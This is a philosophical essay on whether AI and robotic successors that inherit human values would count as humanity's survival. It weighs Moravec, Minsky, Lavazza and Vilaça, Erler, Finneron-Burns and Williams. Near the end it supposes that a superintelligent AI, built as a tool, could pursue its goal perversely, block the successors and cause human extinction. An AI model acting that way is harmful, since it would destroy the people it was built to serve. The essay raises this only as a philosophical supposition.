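# Whether It Matters That Artifacts Carry On Their Makers' Values, and Whether That Counts as Survival

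## What it means for artifacts to carry on their makers' values

Artificial succession is the idea that machines could take the place of humans once humans are gone. These machines are artifacts, meaning things people make on purpose, and the relevant ones here are mainly AI systems and robots that can act for themselves. A successor is an artifact its makers intend as a replacement for a particular person, or for humanity, once that person or humanity is gone. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating*, names the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as earlier writers who suggested that such a replacement could be desirable. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), proposals to let AI systems succeed humanity have gained momentum in recent years.

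In the scenario considered here, the climate has become too harsh for human bodies, but slowly enough that people could foresee their extinction and prepare for it. The last human has died, and the machines people built still repair one another, draw power from solar fields and consult the libraries left behind. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose building robotic heirs as a fallback for this kind of disaster. They also assume a slow threat, because a sudden one such as nuclear war would leave no time to build the heirs unless people had started early.

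People who study extinction risk need to decide what is left of the makers in such a world, because their classifications depend on the answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) counts the biological extinction of human beings as an existential catastrophe, but only on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. It adds that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would first have to define continuity. This is hard because "continuity", "values", "same" and "form" each have several meanings, and a writer can switch between them without noticing.

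### Whether it is good, and whether the makers survive

Someone who hopes that machines will carry on human values may want the values themselves to last, because a world with them is better than a world without them. Or they may hope that, through those values, humans will in some sense survive their own extinction.

In ordinary life, people rarely confuse the continuation of someone's values with that person's survival. When a violin teacher dies, her pupils go on playing by her standards and teaching them to others. Her friends may be glad of this, and may even say that she lives on in her pupils, but they still regard her as dead and hold a funeral.

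These questions are easier to confuse when the artifacts are machines, and Erler's commentary is useful because it takes them one at a time. If a person lasts as long as an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs and intentions does (philosophers call this psychological continuity), and if a machine could have such states without having any experiences, then a person might survive as an unconscious AI system. Erler finds these assumptions disputed and not fully persuasive, but grants them for the sake of argument and asks whether that kind of survival would be worth having. Erler suspects that few people would choose extra years in the condition of a sleepwalker, with encyclopaedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at chess but no awareness of either. So a person could survive without the result being good. Conversely, conscious machines that had inherited people's better qualities might make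 for a valuable world even if no human being survived in any of them.

The same split appears when the question is about humanity rather than particular people. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, distinguishes what constitutes humanity from what gives it value. In one of her examples, every human being in the future lives a wretched life. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, then humanity has already ended, although billions of people are still alive, but if flourishing is only what makes humanity valuable, then humanity survives without its value.

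In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli takes another approach to survival, asking what kind of thing each of us is and setting aside, as far as possible, what is valuable about us. On this approach, "we" means you, me and everyone else taken together, and there is no further social object called humanity whose fate would need its own investigation. Others think there is one, which is one reason to treat the survival of persons and the survival of humanity separately.

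### Three meanings of "value"

Suppose a woman loves chamber music. It is one of the values she holds, perhaps along with honesty and a well-kept garden. She also has value herself, and it would be wrong to harm her even if she stopped caring about music. Finally, valuing is something she does, for example when she is moved by a quartet or leaves work early to hear one.

The values a person holds are different from the value she has. Her executors could list the values she held, and a machine could store that list or even act on it. In *Rethinking the Value of Humanity*, MacLean (2025) reviews a collection of essays on "the value of humanity", a phrase that refers there to the value people have, and to what goes wrong when they treat one another in ways that shock the conscience. Many philosophers describe this value as intrinsic. Lavazza and Vilaça define a thing's intrinsic value as the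 value it has solely in virtue of its intrinsic nature, as opposed to its usefulness for something else.

Valuing, finally, is an activity or a standing attitude, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has given the most careful account of it. For Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, to value something is more than to believe that it is valuable. A man may believe that opera is valuable and never give it a thought. Someone who values opera has that belief and normally at least three further things:

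- a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on how it fares;
- a disposition to experience those emotions as deserved;
- a disposition to treat facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

This account covers only valuing. In an interview with 3:AM, Scheffler said that he had not tried to say what value is, or what it means for something to have value.

Scheffler's lectures also help to explain why anyone would care about machines carrying on human values in the first place. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. Most people, he conjectures, would feel profound dismay, although the disaster would not shorten their lives by a day. Part of his explanation is that valuing a thing comes very close, almost as a matter of concept, to wanting it to be preserved. (He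 offers this as a description of himself and of whoever shares the attitude, and does not claim that everybody does.)

Seana Shiffrin, one of the commentators on the lectures, distinguishes between preserving the things people value and preserving the practice of valuing, which Scheffler's explanation leaves close together. A sealed museum full of treasures, for example, would preserve only the things. *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), a reader's notes on her comment, reports that she thinks the worst loss in the asteroid case is the loss of the practice of valuing and of acting on reasons. The loss of particular valued things is less central for her, since some valuable things ought to end and values change anyway. She adds that human extinction would trouble her less if another rational species came afterwards and appreciated what human beings had valued, and why.

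A paper can shift from one meaning to the other within a few pages. *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça's (2024) reply to Erler, begins with the aim of preserving "remnants of human values", which sounds like the values people hold. It later concedes that an AI system that carried out orders without consciousness would not preserve "the value that human beings have". Both statements may be true. A machine could follow human principles exactly and have little or no worth of its own, and a conscious machine with completely foreign interests might have a great deal of worth without carrying on anything of its makers.

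### Being the same and being alike

If two copies of a novel come from the same print run, a customer can correctly call them the same book, and a bookseller can correctly count them as two. The customer means that the copies are alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity or qualitative similarity. The bookseller counts by numerical identity, the relation that each thing has only to itself. *Identity & identities* points out that everyday English uses "same" and "identical" for both relations.

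Similarity comes in degrees, but numerical identity does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* entry gives the example of a poodle and a Great Dane, which are alike in being dogs, though two poodles are more alike. Any number of things can resemble one original without being that original. If a printer makes ten thousand copies of a book, only one of them can be the copy on the shelf.

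A principle known as Leibniz's Law governs numerical identity. It says that if x and y are one thing, then whatever is true of x is true of y:

x = y → for every property F, if x has F, then y has F.

People mostly use the principle that one and the same thing can't differ from itself to show that there are two things. If one copy of a book has a coffee stain on page 40 and the other does not, there must be two copies. Philosophers disagree about whether perfect likeness would also guarantee identity, because some think there could be a universe containing only two exactly similar spheres.

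A cold pan that heats up is still the same pan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) entry describes this kind of change as numerical identity without qualitative identity. So a difference between a woman and a robot in a later decade does not by itself prove that the robot is someone else, because the woman at sixty also differs from the girl she was at six. Likeness does not prove that the robot is the woman, either. To settle the matter, one would need to know which changes a person can survive and which ones end her. Aristotle drew that distinction for things in general. A house survives a coat of paint but no longer exists once it has burned to ashes.

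If somebody burns one copy of the novel, the novel itself is unharmed, because other copies carry the same text. Values seem to be like the text, since two people, or a person and a machine, can hold the same ones, and those values need not end when one holder dies. The dispute about survival is largely about whether a person is more like the text or more like the single copy.

### Three senses of "form"

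For Aristotle, an object is a combination of matter and form, and its form, meaning what kind of thing it is, determines which changes it can survive. The meaning of "form" has shifted since then, and the statement that the human form should continue can mean at least three things.

"Human body" may refer to an outward shape, such as two arms, two legs, a face and a way of walking. Waxworks and humanoid robots can have this shape. The term may also refer to a living human organism, with blood and a metabolism. A person who has lost both legs still has a human body in this second sense, while a waxwork does not. Animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism and lasts only as long as that organism does, concerns bodies in the second sense.

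Functional organisation is the most abstract of the three. It is the pattern of causes and effects in a mind or brain, including what triggers each state and what other states and behaviour result. Philosophers who think this pattern is all that a mind requires can accept that a mind could be made of silicon. The standard illustration is a brain in which surgeons replace the neurons one at a time with chips that do the same work. The organisation stays the same while the material changes completely. Lavazza and Vilaça accept this as a logical possibility but doubt that anyone could ever do it. Sauchelli doubts that machines could have human minds because the kind of consciousness people have may need a biological basis, whatever the organisation.

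An artifact can fit one of these senses without fitting the others. A robot with skin, eyelashes and a convincing walk has a human outward shape, but that won't satisfy someone who cares about human bodies or someone who cares about how the machine thinks.

### Four cases

A machine meant to succeed one particular person would need different information from one meant to succeed humanity. For the individual, Lavazza and Vilaça would load a large stock of memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, and would extract character traits from the record of the person's life. The memory of a successor to humanity would instead consist of knowledge of the present world and experiences typical of human beings, perhaps outstanding ones. Such a machine could be an excellent heir to humanity without being a way for any particular person to survive.

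Four imagined worlds keep these factors apart. In each of them the human beings are all dead, and the machines did not kill them.

| Case | What remains | Acts for itself | Human shape | Human values | One person's memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An archive | No | No | On record only | On record at most |
| B | Humanoid robots with unrelated goals | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C | Machines with no human shape that hold human knowledge and values | Yes | No | Yes | No |
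| D | Humanoid robots, each with one named person's memories and character | Yes | Yes | Yes, as that person held them | Yes |

Case A is a complete record of human knowledge and of what people cared about, with no agent to read it. The idea has supporters. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collects arguments from speakers on AI, including one for sending human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. In Case B, the robots walk, gesture and smile like people, but spend centuries sorting gravel by colour.

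The machines in Case C look like nothing in particular, just racks, cables and wheeled tools, but they know what humans knew and pursue what humans thought worth pursuing. *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) describes something similar, silicon successors that are physically non-human but inherit human-like cognition. Case D resembles the plan in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, which the paper also discusses. In the novel, a mother whose daughter Josie may die commissions a perfect likeness of the girl, so that a robot that has studied Josie's manner and attitudes can take her place.

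The four cases leave open whether any of the machines is conscious, and the answer may change how a reader judges a case. None of the cases includes a living human body, so all four are what Émile Torres calls terminal extinctions, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears. Whether any is also a final extinction, which leaves no successors, depends on what counts as a successor.

People who hold the transmission view, that what matters is passing on the makers' values and intellect, would choose C or D and would not care which of them had faces. Those who hold the bodily-form view would prefer D to C, and might see some value in B, if they mean outward shape. If they mean human bodies, they will find that all four lack them. Those who say that an heir to our values is still not us would consider only D as a way for any particular person to survive, and may well reject it too.

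## The view that passing on values and intellect is what matters

Two early defences of the transmission view came from researchers who worked on thinking machines. Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, defended it in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and Marvin Minsky did so in a 1994 article in *Scientific American*. Both expected machines to take over from human beings but did not regard this as a disaster, because they thought of the machines as a kind of children.

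### From genes to culture to machines

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) treats the history of life as a history of stored information. For about three billion years the information was stored in DNA, and trying anything new meant growing a new body. Then animals evolved nervous systems that could learn, which let them make and keep discoveries within their own lifetimes. Language let people share what they had learned, and information machinery sped this up further. Moravec thinks the next step is machines with minds as good as ours. Once they exist, he argues, culture can keep developing without the genes that started it.

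He calls this a "genetic takeover", a phrase from the title of a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, according to *Memetic Takeover*. Passages collected in *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children* also show why he minds so little about the genes. When someone dies, her genes usually survive in her children and other relatives, but much of what she learned is gone. Moravec calls this "devastating for our other half", meaning the mind.

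To show that machines could get this far, he estimated how much computing a brain does. The retina sends about a million signals ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each one. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he chose a compromise factor of 10,000:

- retina: 1,000,000 signals × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second
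- brain: 1 billion × 10,000 = 10 trillion instructions per second

He expected supercomputers to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty, if computing kept getting cheaper at the same rate. The factor of 10,000 is a guess. More importantly, the estimate covers only processing power, and a machine could run 10 trillion instructions a second without caring about anything that human beings cared about.

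Moravec doesn't promise that values will last. In his picture, people who have moved into machines start editing their own minds. They begin by making themselves slower to get bored, and eventually trade memories and skills so freely that each remembers mostly other people's experiences. He expects knowledge, and the ability to get more of it, to last. His history of information gives no particular reason to think that values will last as well, since a culture can keep its libraries while its members change their views about what is worth reading.

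Moravec also admits that having heirs would not satisfy him. He writes that it would be disappointing to spend a long life listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. So he adds a second proposal, in which a robot surgeon copies a living brain into a computer layer by layer and the patient wakes up in a new body. Whether the patient would survive this is a question about personal identity, but Moravec would have little need for the procedure if he thought that people already survived in their mind-children.

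Minsky (1994) begins *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* with the limits of human bodies and minds. People wear out, and centuries of better health care have not raised the maximum lifespan beyond about 115 years. They also learn slowly. Minsky cites Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who reviewed many memory experiments and found that people could not learn and later remember more than about two bits a second for any extended period. Learning at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would add up to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held. Minsky proposes replacing body parts as they fail, first hearts and muscles and eventually pieces of the brain, until people have turned themselves into machines.

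He therefore sees little sense in asking whether machines will replace us, as if there were an "us" and a "them". He concludes that robots will inherit the earth, but that "they will be our children". In his view, we owe our minds to every creature that took part in the struggle of evolution, and our job is to keep all this work from ending in "meaningless waste".

Minsky's argument from gradual replacement does not extend to robots built from scratch. A woman who has replaced her own body piece by piece may have good reason to refuse to draw a line between herself and the machine. But if her neighbours build a robot from scratch and then die, they have not become the robot, and there is an obvious line between the "us" that has gone and the "them" that is left. The remark about waste is also weaker than it sounds, because the creatures that struggled to survive were not working towards minds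 like ours, so nobody's plan fails if those minds come to an end. Minsky could say instead that losing minds would be a great loss because they are valuable and took a very long time to arise, but that assumes that minds are what matters.

Neither man writes out his argument in steps. The part they share goes roughly like this:

1. What people prize in themselves is mostly mind and culture.
2. Genes and bodies matter mainly because they carry mind and culture.
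3. Machines will be able to carry and develop both without human help.
4. Machines that people have made and taught are related to people as children are to parents.
5. It is no disaster for parents if their children outlive them and take their place.
6. So it would be no disaster if such machines outlived us and took ours.

Some recent work on evolution may seem to support the second premise. In a paper in *BioScience*, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue that culture is overtaking genetics as the main force in human evolution. Wood says in Nautilus' *Has culture overtaken genes in human evolution* that cultural evolution "eats genetic evolution for breakfast". Waring explains in Genetic Literacy Project's *Genes take a back seat as culture drives human evolution forward* (2025) that they found culture solves problems much faster than genetic evolution does.

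However, culture can evolve faster than genes and still depend on them. Waring and Wood are describing human beings, who still have bodies. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, in a chapter of the National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2010), argue that human genes and human culture evolve together. For example, genes that let adults digest milk became common where people kept cattle. On this picture, culture could not be transferred from human bodies to something else, because culture and the body have been shaping each other all along.

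Moravec's history also does not show what people ought to value. Rumours spread faster than genes too, but that does not make them more valuable. The first premise is a claim about value, so a reader who values her own body, or seeing her grandmother's face in her daughter's, can accept all of the history and still reject the premise.

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, also attacks the third premise. It argues that Moravec has to describe the machine future in terms that appeal to human beings, but the machines may not recognise any of those terms. Our distant lemur-like ancestor could not have imagined a good human life, and the article holds that we share more with that ancestor than the machines would share with us. We cannot even count on the machines to be curious about us, since curiosity is a human characteristic. This is a serious problem for Moravec,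 whose machines redesign themselves without limit. It is less serious for a plan in which the makers choose the machines' dispositions and try to make those dispositions last, though such a plan has to explain how the makers would do the choosing.

### Whether the machines would be children

This argument relies heavily on the comparison with children, and parts of the comparison are sound. Most parents hope their children will outlive them, and hardly anyone thinks a child must be a copy of its parents to be worth having. Adoption shows that the bond between parent and child does not require shared genes. Moravec adds that today's machines need constant care, as newborns do, and will mature into something as complex as their makers.

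The philosopher John Danaher has since defended the idea on different grounds. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, he argues that making such beings could give our lives more meaning. One of his reasons appeals to a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that go on after we die. This benefits people alive now, who could enjoy it whether the offspring took their place or lived alongside their human descendants.

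Parents do not design their children, though. They choose a partner and perhaps a school, but nobody chooses the child's temperament. Minsky recognizes this difference and expects it to shrink. He writes that people are now conceived by chance, but that parents could someday have them "composed" to order. He then asks how many mind-children we should make and who should decide their attributes, but he doesn't answer either question. The makers of a machine have to answer both, because a machine has no temperament until somebody gives it one or sets up the process that produces it.

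Parents do not usually have children as replacements. Most people would feel uneasy about a couple who conceived a second child to stand in for one who was dying. When children take over from their parents, they do so gradually, within families, towns and trades that continue throughout. If the last human generation handed over to machines, all of those would end at once unless the machines kept them going.

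Moravec writes of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and parents have good reason to fear children who would usurp them. A forum writer also argues from family in *Why I am not a successionist*. He would not let anyone kill or sterilise his relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and he thinks his preference for his own kind extends to humanity. But he says he could understand someone who thought humanity's end was inevitable and was glad that other beings would continue. His objection therefore applies to people who would bring about the replacement, and hardly applies to those who would only prepare for it.

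Another problem is that comparing machine successors to children does not support the view that passing on values is what matters. Parents' love does not normally depend on whether their children share their values. A devout couple may be sad that their son has left the church, but they don't conclude that they might as well not have had him. If machine successors are worth having because they carry on our values, they are less like children than like an apprentice whom a craftsman trains to take over his workshop, and whom he would replace if the apprentice had no interest in the craft. The comparison with children instead gives a reason to care about the machines whatever they turn out to value.

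### Lavazza and Vilaça's fallback

Lavazza and Vilaça's argument does not depend on the comparison with children, because they propose successors only as a last resort. They start from the claim that human beings collectively have intrinsic value, for which they rely on the philosopher Guy Kahane's work on whether humanity matters on a cosmic scale.

In Lavazza and Vilaça's account, Kahane argues that a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the total intrinsic value of the domain it belongs to. He adds that life on Earth has intrinsic value and that, if nothing of value exists elsewhere, it accounts for all the value in the universe. Most people also assume that human beings are worth far more than other animals, and if so, humans collectively have more cosmic significance than anything else.

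The intrinsic value of life on Earth doesn't depend on whether we are alone, though its share of the universe's value does. Earth would supply all of the universe's value if it were the only planet with valuable life, but only a thousandth if 999 other planets had life of equal worth. The extinction of life on Earth would destroy the same amount of value in either case. The case for successors therefore needs only the premise that human life has positive intrinsic value. Kahane's reasoning leaves open whether the value is positive. He notes that pessimists can accept that terrestrial life has intrinsic value but think that the value is negative.

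From here Lavazza and Vilaça infer that people facing extinction should transfer their value to their heirs. The word "transfer" causes trouble. Since intrinsic value depends on a thing's own nature, nobody can hand it over like a house. A machine could have intrinsic value only by having the right nature itself. What people can hand over is the values they hold, along with their knowledge and habits. (Lavazza and Vilaça concede that Kahane would probably see only instrumental value in machines without consciousness.)

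The slow disaster in this scenario might be irreversible climate change, with no way to move enough people to another planet. Robot copies would then replace some people while others were still alive, and robots already at work would help the last survivors find a suitable copy before dying.

Each robot would learn by observing its person, as the robot Klara does with Josie in Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*. It would pick up everything it could detect, from posture and voice to tastes, purposes and affection for particular people. Lavazza and Vilaça also note that Klara comes to believe, without being taught, that the Sun has special powers, and gives up one of her own components in the hope of helping Josie. They conclude that new inclinations might arise in such machines and change how they treat one another. In the novel Josie recovers, so nobody finds out whether Klara could have taken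 her place.

For memory, they would rely on the recorded stories and sensations already described, since they reject a direct upload from the brain as science fiction. This is much more modest than Moravec's surgery, which tries to copy the mechanism that produces a person's thoughts. They would collect only what that mechanism has produced. If Minsky's figure of three billion bits is anywhere near right, a lifetime of memories would be easy to store but hard to capture. A woman who records the story of her wedding, for example, leaves out whatever she has forgotten or would rather not tell. Skills are harder still to record, because it is difficult to explain how to do something like ride a bicycle.

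Nobody could build billions of such robots, so most people would have no successor. Lavazza and Vilaça list the awkward questions this raises. Should only the young have one? Should criminals be left out? The rich might buy their way in unless the authorities set fair rules. If rich experience is what gives a life its value, artists might come first, or old people, or those who have suffered a great deal. (This is a strange reason for choosing whom to copy if, as the authors expect, the copies would probably have no experiences at all.)

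The successors to humanity as a whole would start from average human psychology, with certain selected characteristics added. The average is not an obvious starting point, since the average person has some bad habits. A good society may also need a mixture of people, which someone or something would have to choose. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that a population of kind, submissive Klaras would make the best possible world, because toughness sometimes helps people live together too.

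### Letting an algorithm choose

They would give that decision to a machine-learning system. It would choose which individuals to copy and which basic traits all the successors share. They expect the shared traits to include rationality, an aversion to harming others and a tendency to appreciate what humans appreciate.

They admit that a democratic vote looks more defensible because it respects people's autonomy, allows wide participation and limits the power of whoever decides. But they think cultures, religions and interests are so deeply divided that majorities would find the question almost impossible to settle, especially with extinction approaching. They also argue that human judgement is biased and inconsistent. Societies already leave many technical and medical questions to experts, and they think a well-trained algorithm could be a "super-expert" without the experts' biases. Finally,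 no one will be around to correct a mistake. They add that people could vote to hand the decision to the algorithm, which would give it some democratic backing.

A surgeon knows more than her patient about how to remove a tumour, but the patient decides whether a longer life is worth the side effects. Choosing the character of humanity's successors is largely a judgment about values, like the patient's, so the comparison with experts has limited use. Nobody could correct a mistake later, but that is as much a reason to distrust an algorithm as to distrust a vote.

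It is harder to say whether an algorithm can pick out what Lavazza and Vilaça call "our better angels" unless someone has first decided which values are good. They describe three ways of training such a system.

In supervised learning, people give the system examples together with the right answers. Suppose the trainers collect thousands of records of human conduct and mark each one "keep" or "leave out". The system then looks for the rule *f* that makes this total as small as possible:

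L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)

Here each *x* is a record of conduct, each *y* is the trainers' verdict on it, and *L* is a penalty for disagreeing with that verdict. If a man reports his brother to the police for theft, trainers who prize honesty will mark him "keep", while those who prize loyalty will mark him "leave out". Each group can train a system that matches its verdicts perfectly, and the two systems will choose different successors. The score measures how well a system agrees with its trainers, so it can't show which trainers were right.

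Unsupervised learning requires no judgments, because the system only looks for patterns. It might find that some people are quick to fight and others slow, but not which group ought to have successors. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions and receives rewards, and somebody has to decide what to reward.

Lavazza and Vilaça more or less grant this in their details. They would train the algorithm on general characteristics "such as prosocial attitudes, non-violence", which are moral choices that people make before the training starts and that others could dispute. A soldier who fought to liberate a concentration camp was violent, and many would want him among the better angels. Lavazza and Vilaça acknowledge that the task has a normative side. In their reply to Erler, they leave aside the controversy over which conception of ethics or justice such systems should follow.

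A defender of the algorithm could suggest training it on everyone's judgements, so that no small group would impose its own. This would amount to a vote in which a man who left ten thousand messages and a diary had more influence than a woman who left nothing in writing. The designers could correct for this, but they would have to decide how. Requiring the algorithm to be fair and open to inspection, as Lavazza and Vilaça do, would help people notice such choices, but people would still have to make them.

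The algorithm could still be useful. Almost everyone agrees that cruelty is bad and that successors should be able to cooperate. A machine might be much better than a parliament at finding a mixture of characters that achieves aims like these, and it might reveal conflicts between the aims that nobody had noticed. But this would only help people carry out a decision about values, and Lavazza and Vilaça turned to the algorithm because people could not agree on that decision.

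They also want a system that works well in cases unlike those in its training. All the training data would come from societies of living humans, while the successors would live on a planet where no human could survive. Nobody could test the choice under those conditions until it was too late to change it.

### Glannon's doubts

The philosopher Walter Glannon criticised the proposal in a commentary. This report takes his objections from the reply by Lavazza and Vilaça, whose summary may not do the objections full justice because their own work was the target.

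One of his worries, as they report it, concerns the "freedom to fall". He asks whether an algorithm that always made the right moral decisions would be superior to fallible humans. Many people think that a person who could not do wrong would deserve little credit for doing right. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that no machine would be infallible. The successors would start out without some of our selfish and aggressive tendencies and some of our mental biases. But they would need some freedom to cope with a changing environment, and how they would behave in it is unpredictable, so there is no guarantee that they would build an ideal society.

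That is a reasonable answer to Glannon, but it weakens the rest of the plan. The more freedom the successors have, the less it matters which traits the algorithm picked, because those traits are only a starting point. The original paper already allowed that the robots might compete for energy and turn aggressive if it became scarce. Stricter controls would protect the chosen values better, but they would also bring back Glannon's worry.

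His other doubt is that successors built on human concepts are not guaranteed to be much better than we are, while human norms will not apply to successors that are totally different from us. Lavazza and Vilaça agree with both points and accept that no objective "view from nowhere" provides a universal model of what is right. They reply that people have made undeniable moral progress without such a model, and that better tools might speed up that progress.

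History gives this reply some support, since people abolished slavery without first agreeing on the foundations of ethics. But they could call the result progress because they had a standard to judge it by, even if it was only their own. An algorithm can speed up progress towards a standard once it has been given one, and when the standards of different groups conflict, someone still has to decide which counts.

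### Whether planning for heirs gives up too soon

Erler raises a more practical objection in *AI Successors Worth Creating*. He worries that the proposal accepts human extinction too quickly, and that the effort of building successors might be better put into preventing the disaster, including any that AI might cause. He then offers a reply in the proposal's defence. Nobody can be sure that prevention will succeed, and refusing to think about the worst case may be irresponsible, so it could be wise to build successors as an insurance policy.

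Lavazza and Vilaça address the same comparison in their reply. They deny that they accept extinction quickly, and say that people can use AI to prevent it while also developing successors in case prevention fails. The two aims are compatible, but they may compete for the same engineers and money, and Erler's point was about where those would do the most good.

Some invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and that the human future is worth 100 units. One remaining sum of money could lower the chance of extinction to 9 per cent, or it could raise the chance of having working successors ready from zero to one half. If a world of successors is worth *w* units, the two options compare as follows:

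- prevention: 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit
- successors: 0.10 × 0.5 × *w* = 0.05*w* units

The money should go to successors only if *w* is more than 20, meaning their world would be worth more than a fifth of ours. So even someone who accepts the insurance argument has to ask how valuable the world after extinction would be. Erler asks this next, and his doubts come mainly from the possibility that the successors would not be conscious.

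If extinction were certain, spending on prevention would achieve nothing and the objection would disappear. Lavazza and Vilaça rely on that case when they say their proposal would be worth considering once extinction had proved unavoidable. But the robots take a long time to build and train, so the work would have to start while prevention was still possible. Insurance can also make people careless, and a government that believed robots would preserve humanity's values might try a little less hard to prevent extinction.

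The policy also might not cover a major risk, extinction caused by a superintelligent AI. Erler points out that such an AI might stop the successors from ever being built. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be able to resist it if enough of them were ready. Erler replies that anyone who had machines that could do that would already have solved the problem of AI safety, and could use the same machines to keep human beings alive.

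Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the destructive AI might itself count as a "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what they had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had descendants, some of them good. Erler thinks the AI is unlikely to qualify, because a system that people designed purely as a tool, and that then pursued its goal perversely, would have few of the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in an heir. Such a machine might hold every fact that humans ever discovered, but it would have inherited their intellect without their values, so nobody who wants both to continue should accept it as a successor.

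## The view that the human body or form matters

Even if machines inherited all the knowledge and values that the transmission view requires, many people would feel that something important had ended, because there would be no human beings. Defenders of the bodily-form view think this feeling is right, so they have to explain what such machines would lack.

### Why Finneron-Burns keeps the body

Finneron-Burns starts with the simplest definition, that humanity is all living human beings and ends when the last of them dies. She finds it inadequate because humanity seems to be over in some cases where people live on. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can barely keep themselves alive and will never rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. A third is the world of wretched lives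 described earlier. If humanity has ended in these cases, its survival requires more than living human bodies.

One could conclude that humanity consists of abilities, achievements and flourishing, and that the body doesn't matter. Finneron-Burns finds this idea in two philosophers who write about existential risk. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. She tests the idea on a world in which everyone has uploaded their minds into machines, or in which artificial intelligence has itself become conscious. These machines make discoveries, have emotions, may live longer than we do, and feel no physical pain because they have no nerves. If humanity is only a set of abilities and achievements, it still exists in this world and is doing better than ever. The philosopher Derek Shiller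 argues from similar premises that people should engineer their own extinction to free up resources for artificial beings, if those beings would have much better lives than ours.

Finneron-Burns suspects that many readers will object that what matters is intelligence in human bodies and culture that human beings make. But she says that anyone who holds this view must explain why bodies matter, apart from what people can do with them. Including bodies in the definition of humanity doesn't remove the need for an explanation.

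Her own explanation uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots did the reasoning would not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it might matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. So she defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and concludes that intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction.

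Sauchelli objects that kinship can guide rational choices, such as choosing one policy over another, only if there is a strong enough reason why it should matter to us. For example, a manager may feel real warmth towards applicants from her home town, but that doesn't justify hiring them.

Finneron-Burns does not supply the further reason. She reports that kinship matters to us, and Sauchelli is asking why it should. Her cases don't help either. The first three show that reason, culture and flourishing belong in the definition. Only the uploads test whether bodies do, and Bostrom and Ord disagree with her about those. In a footnote she also considers that *Homo sapiens* might disappear by evolving into another species. She presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing bad in this, and takes it as a sign that the species itself is not really what people care about preserving.

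Sauchelli describes a case that is harder for this view, in which the environment deteriorates and people gradually replace their bodies with non-biological material until only the upper parts of their brains, or their nervous systems, are left. They may later decide to go back to flesh. He suspects that many people who worry about extinction would not count this as extinction. Most of us would probably still feel kinship with these people, as we would with a friend who had an artificial heart and two artificial legs, so the kinship does not seem to depend on a complete human body.

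Even if kinship were a good reason to prefer a human future to a machine future, it would not support Finneron-Burns's conclusion that a machine future would be no better than an empty one. A woman may love her own son far more than the boy next door and still be very glad that the boy next door survived a flood.

The definition can't explain it either. A string quartet that loses its cellist is no longer a quartet, but the other three can still play trios. Similarly, machines with reason, culture and flourishing might fail to be humanity and still be much better than nothing. Finneron-Burns's own distinction between what constitutes humanity and what gives it value allows for this.

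Her earlier work suggests a narrower role for kinship. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) takes a contractualist approach, on which an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Of four possible reasons why extinction might be wrong, she rules out the loss of future people and the loss of rational life and civilisation. That leaves the suffering and death of people who already exist and the psychological harm to them. Kinship could then matter if the last generation were distressed at having no human beings after them, but nobody would be left to have a complaint once the last person had died.

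### Williams on loyalty to one's own kind

Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, the essay Finneron-Burns borrows from, gives a fuller defence of siding with human beings. He argues that people can favour their own species without believing that it ranks highest. He thinks there is no such ranking, because there is no cosmic point of view from which to make one, and he traces the idea to a religious picture in which God took a special interest in us. He thinks it is equally confused to feel crushed by our insignificance in a vast universe, since that also assumes a cosmic standard, one we fail to meet. We are left with our own point of view, from which human beings unsurprisingly matter a great deal.

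Lavazza and Vilaça want humans to have successors partly because humans may have great cosmic significance, which ought to outlast them. Williams would say that nothing has that kind of significance, and if he is right, this reason for wanting successors fails.

Critics call the preference for humans speciesism, which Peter Singer defined in 1975 as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others, according to *Science and Speciesism*. His book *Animal Liberation* made the charge famous. The term suggests that this bias is like racism. Williams replies that racists, once they had to justify themselves, rarely thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason for anything, so they added false claims about intelligence or character. But when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help for that reason alone, without relying on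 a further belief about how well humans use language.

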